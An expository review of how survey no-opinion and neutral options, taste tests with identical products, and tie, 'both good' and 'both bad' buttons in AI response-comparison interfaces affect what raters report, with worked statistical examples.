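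Suppose that some of the people who said "don't know" were guessing, and that the rest had opinions as firm as other people's. About 41 percent of the "don't know" group would have to be guessing to bring the 94 percent down to 76, and about 50 percent to halve the correlation. These estimates are close to the break-even point and a little higher than the 37 percent that Elkjær and Wlezien calculated for Americans in 2022. They also assume that everyone in the group was either guessing or had a firm opinion, when people may well have had weak leanings, as Smith's continuum from firm opinions to none would suggest. Either way, the results suggest that "don't know" sometimes hides a real opinion, but not always.

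A referendum is also a special case because the Swedes were in the middle of a national campaign about nuclear power and knew they would soon vote. Some who had no opinion at the time of the interview may have formed one by polling day, so their earlier answers could have been accurate when given and still predicted their votes poorly. On an issue with no campaign, fewer people would have had an opinion to report.

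### Does the option make answers more reliable?

If no-opinion options keep out guesses, the answers that remain should be more reliable. Researchers define reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people, with random noise making up the rest. Asking people the same question twice isn't enough to measure it, because someone who changes sides may have guessed or may have had a change of mind. A third interview helps to separate the two. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second sets of answers, and so on, a standard model gives

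$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

If both correlations between neighbouring interviews are 0.54 and the correlation between the first and third is 0.486, reliability is 0.60, and the lower correlation over the longer gap reflects real changes of opinion. If all three correlations were 0.54, the model would imply no real change, and all the inconsistency would be noise. Converse had noticed roughly this second pattern in the 1950s interviews.

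In 1984 Frank Andrews compared many kinds of survey question and found that answers were more reliable when the question had a "don't know" option. This supports the missing-opinion account, but Andrews pooled questions about attitudes with questions about facts, such as how many days a month people did something. Alwin and Krosnick therefore looked only at attitudes. They estimated the reliability of 96 questions from five American panel surveys that interviewed the same people three times. For two question formats, they could compare versions with and without the option.

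| Format | Reliability with "don't know" offered | Reliability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 0.46 (8 questions) | 0.48 (6 questions) |
| Seven-point rating scale | 0.61 (10 questions) | 0.81 (3 questions) |

The figures for the rating scales account for the different gaps between interviews. Alwin and Krosnick had expected a no-opinion option to improve reliability. They counted only people who gave an opinion in all three interviews, so if the option had filtered out guessers, the questions that offered it should have been more reliable. The agree–disagree questions showed almost no difference, and the rating scales that offered the option tended to be less reliable (p = 0.06).

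Three scales are far too few to show that a "don't know" option does harm, and Alwin and Krosnick called a firm conclusion risky. The scales also differed in other ways. Among the same 13 rating scales, the five with a verbal label on every point had an average reliability of 0.78, while the eight with labels only at the ends averaged 0.57. If the three scales without a "don't know" option were mostly fully labelled, the labels could explain much of the gap. Alwin and Krosnick suggested another explanation, that people who would choose "don't know" may pick the middle of the scale every time when they can't. Their answers would be perfectly reliable without reporting any opinion, which is another reason not to treat reliability as proof of meaning.

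Alwin and Krosnick also estimated reliability for the eight policy questions in the 1950s panel that Converse used. It averaged 0.46, so more than half of the variation in the answers was noise, even though the interviewers had gone out of their way to make "no opinion" acceptable. Alwin and Krosnick drew no single conclusion. The noise might have been worse without this filter, the filter might have failed to remove people who guess, or Converse might have overestimated how many there were. If the filter did fail, that would count against using no-opinion options to clean data, even if Converse was right that many people have no opinions.

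An experiment can avoid comparing different questions by asking similar people the same question with and without the option. McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, did this in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. The questions covered self-esteem, attitudes to lawyers, and anomia, a feeling of being cut off from society. McClendon and Alwin found no evidence that filters improved reliability, and the filter may have reduced it for self-esteem.

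This result is more trustworthy than the comparison of 13 rating scales, but its subject matter favours the satisficing view. Nearly everyone has some opinion of themselves, so a no-opinion filter on self-esteem questions will remove few non-attitudes and mostly lose answers from people who could have given them. The experiment gives good reason to leave out the filter on familiar subjects, but it can't show what happens with an obscure law or an unfamiliar tax, where more people would have to guess.

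### Options that put people off

People can also decline to answer because the survey has made them doubt themselves. A mild filter adds something like "or do you have no opinion on that?" to the end of a question. A stronger filter first asks whether the person has thought enough about the issue to take a side. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *'No Opinion'-Filters*, showed in a series of experiments that stronger wording makes people expect harder questions and worry that they won't know enough to answer them.

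This explains why stronger filters produce more no-opinion answers, and neither side of the dispute would be quite right about the additional people who drop out. They have opinions, contrary to Converse's account, but they aren't avoiding work, since they may be quite willing to answer the ordinary question. The survey loses their opinions, as it does with satisficing, but the remedy is different. Telling these people that the question needs no special knowledge might bring them back, while urging them to try harder would do little.

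Krosnick recognises that people say "don't know" for reasons other than low effort. *Scale sensitive response behavior*, an article on how answer scales affect responses, summarises a list of reasons that he and Leandre Fabrigar published in 1997. Besides satisficing and a lack of knowledge, the list includes mixed feelings or a neutral view on a scale without a middle point, failure to understand the question, and uncertainty about what the points on the scale mean. Some of these respondents have a view that the questionnaire gives them no accurate way to report. Removing "don't know" would make them all answer, but someone with evenly mixed feelings would have to pick a side more or less at random.

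### Evidence from the wider literature

In the review by Roberts and colleagues, most studies of "don't know" answers fit satisficing theory. Response-order effects, such as choosing the first acceptable answer, were the only other standard sign of satisficing with comparably consistent support. These studies show who says "don't know" and when, but not how good an answer those people would otherwise have given, which is what someone deciding whether to offer the option most needs to know.

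The way researchers measured ability makes the evidence harder to interpret. Thirty-six articles used people's highest level of education and only five used a test of cognitive skill, so the problem with education in the referendum survey affects much of the literature. Five articles looked at whether people already had an opinion, which the review counts as a form of ability, following Krosnick's theory. A person with no opinion is then more likely to satisfice by definition, so a "don't know" from such a person supports satisficing theory and the missing-opinion account equally well.

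Roberts and colleagues also warn that journals may have been less willing to publish studies that found no effect, which would make the theory look more successful than it is. Few researchers have tested it against rival theories or asked whether people decide to save effort or fall into quick, automatic answers. A warning or a small payment might influence a deliberate choice but would probably have less effect on a habit people don't notice.

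*Scale sensitive response behavior* notes that newer studies still disagree about whether a "don't know" option affects data quality. One article in the review, by Sara Dolnicar and Bettina Grün (2014), states the opposite conclusion to Krosnick and colleagues in its title, *Including Don't Know Answer Options in Brand Image Surveys Improves Data Quality*. Brand surveys often ask people about companies they have barely heard of, and someone who has never flown with an airline can't work out whether its staff are friendly by thinking harder.

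## Neutral midpoints and no-preference answers to identical products

A tie is more like a neutral midpoint, the middle answer on an opinion scale (such as "neither agree nor disagree"), than like a "don't know". On the five-point comparison scale that Lambert describes, the tie is the midpoint. A rater who answers "about the same" claims that neither response is better, while someone who answers "don't know" about an airline's staff makes no claim about how friendly they are. The rater's claim can be wrong, and anyone who counts the tie as a half-vote takes it at face value.

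Survey researchers have often tested midpoints by offering one to only a random half of a sample. More people choose the middle when it is offered. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, leaving it out barely changed the balance between the two sides. Graham Kalton and colleagues in 1980 and George Bishop in 1987 found changes, but in no consistent direction. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, argue that such experiments can't show why people choose the middle. The results would look the same whether neutral people had to pick a side when there was no midpoint, or people with a leaning used the midpoint to save effort.

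### People in the middle and people with no idea

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith suspected that a third group also chose the midpoint, namely people who had no opinion and preferred not to admit it. With the usual wording, somebody who never thinks about the Prime Minister can truthfully say that they neither agree nor disagree that the Prime Minister is doing a good job, and so can somebody who has weighed up the record and found it middling. A midpoint that names a policy, such as keeping the marijuana laws "the same as now", suits people without an opinion less well.

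To find out how many people use the midpoint in this way, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith used a 2008 face-to-face survey of 3,113 people in Britain by the polling firm Ipsos MORI. Each person answered one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified foods outweighed the dangers. Interviewers showed a card with five answers, the middle one neutral. "Don't know" wasn't on the card, but interviewers recorded it if people volunteered it.

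Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen the midpoint what they meant by it. People could say that they didn't really have an opinion, that their opinion was "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. Those who said neither fitted explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted these explanations where they could.

| Question | Chose the midpoint | Of these, had no opinion | Of these, were neutral | Unclear |
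|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 30% | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified foods | 27% | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Asked about the European Commission, 29 percent of people openly said "don't know". Adding those who first chose the midpoint but had no opinion raises the share without an opinion to 52 percent. Only about 5 percent held a neutral view.

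Sturgis, Roberts and Smith chose obscure subjects to get plenty of people without opinions, and they expect fewer hidden "don't knows" on familiar subjects. Their follow-up question also had no answer for people who could have found a leaning with more thought. Such a person might well say "I don't really have an opinion", which is roughly true at that moment and ends the questioning. Some of the 79 percent may therefore have been satisficing.

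In 2009, Neil Malhotra, Jon Krosnick and Randall Thomas looked for hidden leanings more directly by asking people who chose a midpoint whether they leaned to one side. If the midpoint hid real leanings, adding the follow-up answers should have improved predictions of other things the original answers ought to predict. It brought no significant improvement, and grouping these leaners with people who had mildly taken a side from the start made the predictions worse. They concluded that people at the midpoint "belonged there". This is evidence against low effort, from a team that included the main author of satisficing theory. But as Sturgis, Roberts and Smith point out, it doesn't rule out that many of those people had no opinion at all.

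### Saving face

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith compared people who openly said "don't know" with people who first chose the midpoint and then admitted to having no opinion. The midpoint group tended to be more interested in the subject, which is close to the opposite of satisficing theory's prediction that people who care about a subject will take the easy way out less often. On the European Commission, 46 percent of the midpoint group were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30 percent of the "don't know" group. On genetically modified foods, 36 and 24 percent were interested in science. The gap on nanotechnology was smaller, at 38 and 32 percent, and could be chance (p = 0.086).

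Sturgis, Roberts and Smith call it face-saving when respondents choose the midpoint to avoid admitting they have no opinion. A person who claims to follow politics may be embarrassed to have no view of the European Commission, and the midpoint looks like a considered position. In the researchers' definitions, a face-saver has no opinion, whereas a satisficer could find one with more effort.

Interested people might also just have been more careful to choose one of the answers on the card. To check, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked a new sample two of the questions that October and printed "don't know" on the card for half of the sample. This hardly changed the share choosing the midpoint, which was 25 percent without the printed option and 24 percent with it for the European Commission, and 28 and 25 percent for genetically modified foods. In all four groups, roughly seven or eight in ten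 of those who chose the midpoint again turned out to have no opinion. Printing "don't know" did raise the share giving that answer about the Commission from 24 to 31 percent, but the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken a side.

The evidence that embarrassment explains these answers is still indirect, because nobody measured embarrassment. These respondents also faced an interviewer in person, and raters who work alone at a screen have less reason to feel embarrassed. Even so, someone hired as a medical expert may not want to press "cannot judge" and may find "about the same" less embarrassing. If so, adding a "cannot judge" option wouldn't remove all the ties from people who can't tell which response is better.

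### Pressing neutral people to take a side

Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, studied what happens when a survey doesn't accept "neutral" as a final answer. They asked 663 adults in North Carolina whether they favoured more trade agreements like NAFTA, the pact between the United States, Canada and Mexico. The subject was relevant to respondents, since the state had lost about 380,000 manufacturing jobs since NAFTA began and an election was weeks away. Yet 51 percent first answered "neutral". The rest split about evenly, with slightly more against.

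The survey then pressed the neutral respondents to take a side, which produced a majority in favour of trade agreements. Random guesses would have left the two sides about level, so their answers must have leaned towards trade. Cobb and Nance suggest that people who hadn't thought about trade may have followed a cue in the question's wording, much as other respondents had relied on the name of the Monetary Control Act. About three quarters of those who never thought about trade had started out neutral. Among the 17 percent who thought about it often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

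Cobb and Nance also compared people's answers with their voting plans. Almost seven in ten of those who leaned towards trade agreements when pressed intended to vote for the Senate candidate who opposed free trade. This mismatch is weak evidence of empty answers, because people choose senators for many reasons. Even among opponents of trade agreements who had given the subject some thought, 61 percent planned to vote for the candidate who supported free trade. The survey also had no comparison group that answered without a "neutral" option, but it does show that a majority can depend on people who didn't want to take a side.

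### Identical potato chips

In the survey of British adults, many people gave a neutral answer when they had no neutral opinion. In taste tests, people make the opposite error and report a preference they don't have. Food companies often give people two versions of a product and ask which they prefer, with "no preference" as a third answer. Michael O'Mahony, a food scientist at the University of California, Davis, worked with several teams that gave people two copies of the same item presented as if they differed. Food scientists call this an identical pair or a placebo pair. The accurate answer is "no preference", so any other answer is a false preference.

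Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran a series of preference tests with identical products, mostly potato chips, on more than 2,000 people. When the answer sheet had a single "no preference" option, about 30 percent chose it and the rest claimed to prefer one of two identical chips. Listing the option first, second or third made no significant difference, which suggests that people weren't just overlooking it.

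*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) reports similar results from 90 people who tried chips and fruit drinks in three kinds of test. Fewer than 30 percent chose "no preference" in each. People who consistently gave the same preference in one kind of test often contradicted it in another. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019), 96 Americans and 192 Japanese tasted grapefruit juices, and 24 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Japanese reported no preference between identical juices. Korean tasters in the potato chip tests also chose the option less often than Americans.

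Some false preferences may reflect a difference the person really noticed, since no two chips are exactly alike and a second sip of juice can taste different from the first. Two copies of an AI response can be identical to the letter, which makes them a cleaner check on raters. But O'Mahony and colleagues attribute false preferences mostly to the test situation. A person given two samples in a preference test will naturally assume that the samples differ and that the researchers want to know which is better. Psychologists call this unspoken pressure a hidden demand.

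Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the usual pressure to state a preference. Researchers sometimes screen tasters with an identical pair, keeping only those who answer "no preference", which is normally about 20 to 35 percent of them. With the reversed instructions, 80 to 90 percent passed. The chips were identical under either set of instructions, so most of the usual false preferences must depend on what people think is expected of them. The reversed instructions didn't necessarily make people better tasters, because people who are readier to say "no preference" will probably also say it more often about products that differ slightly.

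A more recent theory puts less weight on the wish to please the researcher. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) argue that people sometimes sense that they have a preference, or should be able to form one, before they have seen the options. In their experiments, cues that prompted this feeling made people less likely to choose the middle of three products and more likely to choose an extreme one. The feeling didn't necessarily make them more certain of their choice, and the wish to look good didn't explain the effect. The experiments didn't use identical products, so they support this explanation of false preferences only by analogy. Still, raters hired to compare responses could easily have the same feeling, because their job is to find the better one.

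### How the question changes the rate

When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the share of people choosing any of them rose to as much as 60 percent. More options may have made the answer seem more acceptable. But people picking boxes at random would have produced about the same figures, because "no preference" was one of three boxes on the first sheet and three of five on the longest. Random picking can't be the whole explanation, since a third of the Japanese tasters would then have reported no preference between identical juices, and only 9 percent did.

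Another approach is to ask people how much they like each product and infer the preference from the two ratings. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) tested this with potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people still showed a false preference, though slightly fewer than when they had to name the product they preferred. A six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy produced the fewest false preferences. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the scale's smaller number of categories, not to any change in how people thought. Two ratings are more likely to match on a six-point scale than on a nine-point one, even if people rate no more carefully.

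In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) found that some answer options about buying a product, rather than liking it, also reduced false preferences for chips, milk and orange juice. They describe this as a step towards a solution.

### The identicality norm

If most people state a preference between identical products, a high rate of stated preferences is poor evidence that two products differ. Jeon and colleagues therefore used the answers to identical pairs as a baseline for real tests. In 2012 Daniel Ennis and John Ennis proposed calling this baseline an identicality norm, the expected share of preference answers in a product category when the two samples are the same.

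Suppose the norm for potato chips is 35 percent for each sample and 30 percent for "no preference". A company now tests a new recipe on 100 people. The new chip gets 42 votes, the old one also gets 42, and 16 people have no preference. Counting votes gives a draw, but identical chips should have produced about 35, 35 and 30. A chi-squared test measures the gap:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(42-35)^2}{35} + \frac{(42-35)^2}{35} + \frac{(16-30)^2}{30} \approx 9.3$$

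Identical chips would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. People probably noticed the new recipe and split between those who like it and those who don't. A company that took the draw as proof that nobody would notice the change could lose half its customers.

That calculation treats the norm as exact, but the norm is an estimate from other tasters. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had proposed gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the norm in the example came from only 100 other people, a chi-squared test that allows for chance in both groups gives a statistic of 5.5 instead of 9.3. The p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.06, so the result is no longer significant at the usual level.

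If the norm and the test came from equal numbers of people, treating the norm as exact would produce false positives about 22 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. If the norm came from ten times as many people as the test, the rate would be about 7 percent. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that controlled false positives at ordinary sample sizes and still detected real differences well.

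A norm also has to come from people similar to the tasters being tested. If 100 Japanese tasters drank identical grapefruit juices, about 9 would report no preference, but the American norm predicts 24. An analyst who used the American norm would find strong but false evidence (p = 0.002) of a difference between the juices.

### Separating the difference from the threshold

Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, used identical pairs to estimate people's thresholds. In models of this type, a person's impression of the difference between two samples is the average perceived difference, d′, plus random noise. The person states a preference only if the impression is stronger than a threshold, τ, in one direction or the other. With the noise in each tasting as the unit of measurement,

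$$P(\text{no preference}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau - d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an identical pair d′ is zero, so the share of "no preference" answers gives τ directly. On the grapefruit juice figures, τ is about 0.43 for the Americans and 0.16 for the Japanese. Both groups had identical juices in front of them, and they differed only in how strong an impression they needed before they would report it.

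The model also implies that the "no preference" rate can be a poor guide to how different two products are. If d′ rises from 0 to 0.5 at the American threshold, product A gets 52 percent of the answers and product B 25 percent, but "no preference" falls only from 24 to 23 percent. Lowering the threshold to the Japanese level would cut that rate to about 9 percent without any change in the products.

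### Why few ties need not mean careful work

Outside food tests, people also state preferences between things they may not be able to tell apart. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, tested 92 listeners on short recordings that four computer systems had cleaned of background noise, along with clean originals. In one task, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. They were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't hear the difference, they heard it in about 55 percent of trials.

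In a second task, listeners heard two clips and could answer "no preference", but they stated a preference in 68 percent of trials. Jepsen and Jensen describe that as slightly less than the 70 percent who could pick out the odd clip. After the correction for guessing, however, the share who heard a difference is only 55 percent. The comparison is rough, because picking the odd one out of three clips may be harder than comparing two, but it suggests that listeners sometimes named a favourite when they couldn't hear any difference.

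The same wish to seem competent could cause both errors. On nanotechnology, a neutral answer can hide the lack of an opinion. With identical potato chips, "no preference" may feel like failing the test, because people are expected to know what they like. Effort matters too. Tasting a chip takes seconds, so choosing a tie saves hardly any work. Raters of long AI responses may feel the same pressure to pick a winner, but they can save several minutes per pair by choosing a tie without comparing the responses.

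The two errors can also cancel in the total. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, of which 30 are equally good. They recognise 9 of those 30 as ties, the same rate as with the potato chips, and name a winner in the other 21. They also give low-effort ties to 21 of the 70 pairs in which one response is better. The tie rate is 30 percent, which matches the true share of equal pairs, although 21 of the 30 ties are wrong. If their employer complains about the number of ties, the raters can bring the rate down to 5 percent by picking winners at random, without reading more carefully.

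## How comparison interfaces word tie, both good and both bad

What a rater means by "tie" depends partly on the other buttons on the screen. If there is a "both bad" button, a tie suggests that the responses were at least acceptable. Without one, a tie can also mean that both were useless.

### The buttons on offer

The AI company Cohere used a single tie option when it tested its Command A model against rivals. *Command A* (2025) reports that raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and then chose one of five answers, including "Tie". A tie counted as half a win for each model. The scores show whether a rater who chose "Tie" liked both responses or neither, which the tie alone doesn't show.

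Arena, the public site formerly called LMArena, lets voters mark two bad responses separately from other ties. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced a 2025 release of 140,000 conversations in which each vote is for model A, model B, "tie" or "both_bad". There is no "both good" option, so people who like both responses have to choose "tie". In *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026, Arena asks visitors to vote for the response they prefer. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists no change to the vote options between May and October 2026, so the four options probably still apply.

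LMArena tells visitors that there is "no pressure to vote" if they are unsure which answer is better. NVIDIA describes an arena where raters compare two models' answers to a question about a driving clip. Raters can prefer either answer, strongly or not. They can also choose a tie, mark both answers as bad, or press a button to skip the pair if they can't decide.

The instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* also separate "Tie" from "Both Fail". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* is more explicit. In its check on an automatic scoring system, a tie meant both responses were equally good on the stated criterion. "Both bad / cannot judge" covered wrong or malformed responses and items the rater couldn't judge reliably.

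Across 1,500 pairs, 36.5 percent of the answers were ties and 8.3 percent were "both bad / cannot judge". All of the "both bad / cannot judge" answers came from the four comparisons that looked at a single response from each model. Those four averaged 37 percent ties and 12 percent "both bad / cannot judge", so an interface with only a tie button would have mixed about one bad or unjudgeable pair with every three ties.

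These raters could see the correct answer, so they could easily tell when two responses were equally right. In the same four comparisons, their labels matched an automatic check of the final answers at least 97 percent of the time, counting both kinds of no-winner answer as ties. A high tie rate can therefore be accurate when correctness is the main criterion and the rater knows the answer. Raters who have to check two long responses without help have a much harder time telling whether they are equally correct.

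### Equally good or good enough

A plain tie is a relative judgment, while "both good" and "both bad" are absolute ones. If b is the score a response needs to be acceptable, the three answers mean roughly this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{tie:}\quad & r(A) \approx r(B)\\
\text{both good:}\quad & r(A) > b \ \text{ and } \ r(B) > b\\
\text{both bad:}\quad & r(A) < b \ \text{ and } \ r(B) < b
\end{aligned}
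$$

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include b. It uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions. Arena's ratings have the same limitation. To keep the scale steady, LMArena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and rates every other model relative to it. A model with 1300 points wins more often than Mixtral, but its rating doesn't show whether its answers are useful. A "both bad" vote provides some of that information.

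A rater can think both responses are bad and still prefer one, so "both good" and "both bad" don't literally mean a tie. On a screen that offers "A", "B", "tie" and "both bad", that rater has to choose between naming the better response and reporting that neither was acceptable.

This overlap came up in a dispute about Judge Arena, a site run by the company Atla where people compare AI models that grade other models' work. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked for that option because the models were "horrible". Another user agreed, saying that both graders often gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to something worth 2 and that voters couldn't penalise them for it.

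Atla refused to add a "both bad" option. Its representative argued that "A", "B" and "tie" cover every possibility without overlapping, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre" as well, making judgments slower and more complicated. A user replied that Arena had offered "both bad" for some time without adding further options.

Atla's three answers do cover every possible result of a comparison, as it said, but they can't record that both graders failed, which was the users' complaint. Collecting a score for each response as well as a preference, as Cohere did, avoids this problem but adds work on every pair, including the many with an obvious winner.

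### What merging the answers loses

Even when raters have separate buttons for "tie" and "both bad", analysts may combine the votes. *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face, quotes rating code that gives each model half a win for either a "tie" or a "tie (bothbad)".

Suppose a model rated 1500 is compared with one rated 1300 under the standard Elo formula, and a single vote can move a rating by at most 32 points. The stronger model should win about 76 percent of the time. If the voter presses "both bad" and the system counts half a win for each, the stronger model loses about 8 points and the weaker one gains about 8, even though the voter considered both responses bad.

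A commenter in the same discussion suggested counting "both bad" as a win for human intelligence against both models. Both models would lose points to this imaginary third player, whose rating would serve as the missing b. This would work only if voters applied roughly the same standard, but LMArena tells them to decide for themselves whether responses meet their standards.

The choice of button can also affect the rest of the conversation on Arena. After a vote, visitors can ask a follow-up question, which goes to two new models. If one response won, both new models receive that response as part of the conversation. After a "tie" or "both_bad" vote, each new model receives the previous response from its own side, so after a "both_bad" vote the models may have to continue from answers the visitor has just rejected. About 30 percent of votes come after the first in a session, but LMArena doesn't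 say how many of those follow a "both_bad" vote.

Merging "both good" and "both bad" into one option can also make a research result hard to interpret. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training had made their multilingual language model less helpful. Raters compared responses from the original and the safer version to 200 ordinary prompts. On average, they preferred the original in 36 percent of cases and the safer version in 28 percent, and rated the two "equally good or bad" in the other 36 percent. For Hindi, that last share was 59 percent.

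Üstün and colleagues interpreted the large share of ties as a sign that people found the two versions about equally helpful, which is a reasonable conclusion about the effect of the safety training. But raters had separate labels for "both good" and "both bad", and the combined figure doesn't show how many Hindi ties were of each kind, so readers can't tell whether Hindi speakers mostly had two useful models or none.

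*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counted a tie when raters chose "both good" or "both bad", and also when the two models received equal votes. If one rater prefers A and another prefers B, the votes are equal but neither rater is indifferent. Such a pair might show how tastes differ, whereas a pair that everyone calls "both bad" is more useful for finding prompts that the models can't handle.

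Separating "both good" from "both bad" also helps explain why ties happen. Tang and colleagues suggest that very easy questions produce draws because both models succeed, but draws could also come from very hard questions that both models fail. Their analysis has a single draw category, so it can't directly separate these two kinds of draw.

### Instructions to avoid ties

Some researchers offer a tie option but discourage raters from using it. Üstün and colleagues gave their raters "both good", "both bad" and a label for incomprehensible prompts, and told them, without giving a reason, that tie labels should be "used sparingly". Raters still reported ties in more than a third of the comparisons between the two versions of Aya, but those versions were closely related and may often have given equally good answers. Every rater got the instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced ties.

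In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, raters could choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, when they couldn't analyse the responses or when both were "blunders or garbage". If both responses were good, they had to pick the better one. Someone who read the label without these instructions would misunderstand most of the "Both are equal" answers.

The instructions also let raters prefer one of two bad responses. If one was garbage and 30 to 40 percent of the other was relevant, the rater could choose the second. A rater with a "both bad" button might not report that preference.

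*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) had raters compare models' ideas for images on one aspect at a time. They could choose a tie only if that aspect had no "stable, explainable winner", because the responses were similarly strong, similarly weak, or had advantages that cancelled out. Raters weren't supposed to choose a tie out of uncertainty when one response had a clear advantage. They could flag missing text, translation problems and other faults separately, but still had to choose A, B or a tie where possible.

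Judging one aspect at a time also makes some ties unnecessary. The rater who couldn't weigh one Python script's speed against the other's adaptability could vote for A on speed and B on adaptability. Someone, not necessarily the rater, still has to decide how much each aspect matters.

*Learning When to Trust* explicitly allowed ties, and its instructions told raters they didn't have to force a preference between equivalent answers. This works better for checking correctness, where two right answers are equal, than for comparing two poems.

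Another approach is to drop the tie option but ask how sure the rater is. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which compares conversations with AI agents, raters pick a side and then give their confidence as 0 (a guess), 50 (leaning one way) or 100 (certain). An analyst can treat the zeros as ties or keep the chosen side, but can't tell from a zero alone whether the rater found the conversations equal, didn't understand them or didn't read them.

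### The HelpSteer rules

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, do give a reason for leaving out ties. They wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and get raters to look more closely at small differences. This is close to the satisficing argument against no-opinion options. They built the dataset at the chip company NVIDIA to train reward models, and gave raters seven answers:

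- Response 1 is much better, better or slightly better.
- Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better.
- Neither response is valid.

They took the idea of forcing a choice partly from Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. Meta's raters also had to pick a response, but could call it only "negligibly better". That rating is almost a tie, but the rater still has to choose a winner.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines rank following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and a higher criterion outweighs a lower one. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal taste between responses that are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well. If a rater considers two responses otherwise tied, they should prefer the shorter one, or use their own judgment if both are the same length.

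A small difference can therefore count as a preference under one set of rules and a tie under another. In HelpSteer2, better formatting alone can make a response "slightly better". The raters in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* saw the raw symbols for headings and bold text and had to ignore them.

The option "Neither response is valid" is only for egregious failures, when picking a winner would be pointless. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If both responses could be better but neither has a critical error, the rater must still choose one.

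*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven answers for a larger dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. It added a check that both responses in a pair marked "neither response is valid" had scored 1 or 2 out of 5 on a separate helpfulness rating. The shorter response still won a tie, and raters could also separate otherwise equal responses by typos or by a personal preference for simpler or more complex language.

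HelpSteer3 excluded a comparison if any rater answered "neither", even if the other raters had picked a winner. This keeps a reward model from learning to prefer one bad response over another, but it also means the dataset can't show how often both models failed.

### Ties that come back in the averages

Three to five people judged each pair of responses in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues scored their answers from −3 for "Response 1 is much better" to +3 for "Response 2 is much better", with no zero option for a tie. They averaged the three answers closest to each other and rounded the result. Two votes for "Response 1 is slightly better" and one for "Response 2 is slightly better" average to −1/3, which rounds to zero. The final data could therefore contain ties even though no rater could choose one.

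| Overall result in HelpSteer2 | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Response 1 better or much better | 21.7% |
| Response 1 slightly better | 14.8% |
| No overall preference | 21.9% |
| Response 2 slightly better | 18.5% |
| Response 2 better or much better | 23.1% |

These are shares of pairs after averaging, not of individual answers, and they leave out pairs on which the raters disagreed too widely. Wang and colleagues didn't train on the pairs with no overall preference because they considered them too uncertain.

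The averaging can also turn guesses into apparent agreement. Suppose every rater is indifferent and flips a coin between the two "slightly better" answers. With three raters, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the pair gets an overall winner. With four, at least three agree 62.5 percent of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the procedure picks those three and always reports a slight preference. The extra raters make the result look more certain without adding information about the responses.

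Raters who follow the tie-break rule will all mark the shorter response as slightly better, even if they would have been equally happy with either, so their agreement doesn't necessarily reflect a preference. In HelpSteer2, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still agreed on an overall winner 45.5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. Some of the agreement may reflect such differences, but the tie-break rule and the averaging could also have contributed.

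Wang and colleagues found a different pattern in most of HelpSteer3. For general, science and coding prompts, the most common results were "better" for one side or the other, and fewer fell near the middle. Results for multilingual prompts peaked around zero, as in HelpSteer2. The researchers suggest that one contractor, Scale AI, may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments than Translated, which handled the multilingual work. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection.

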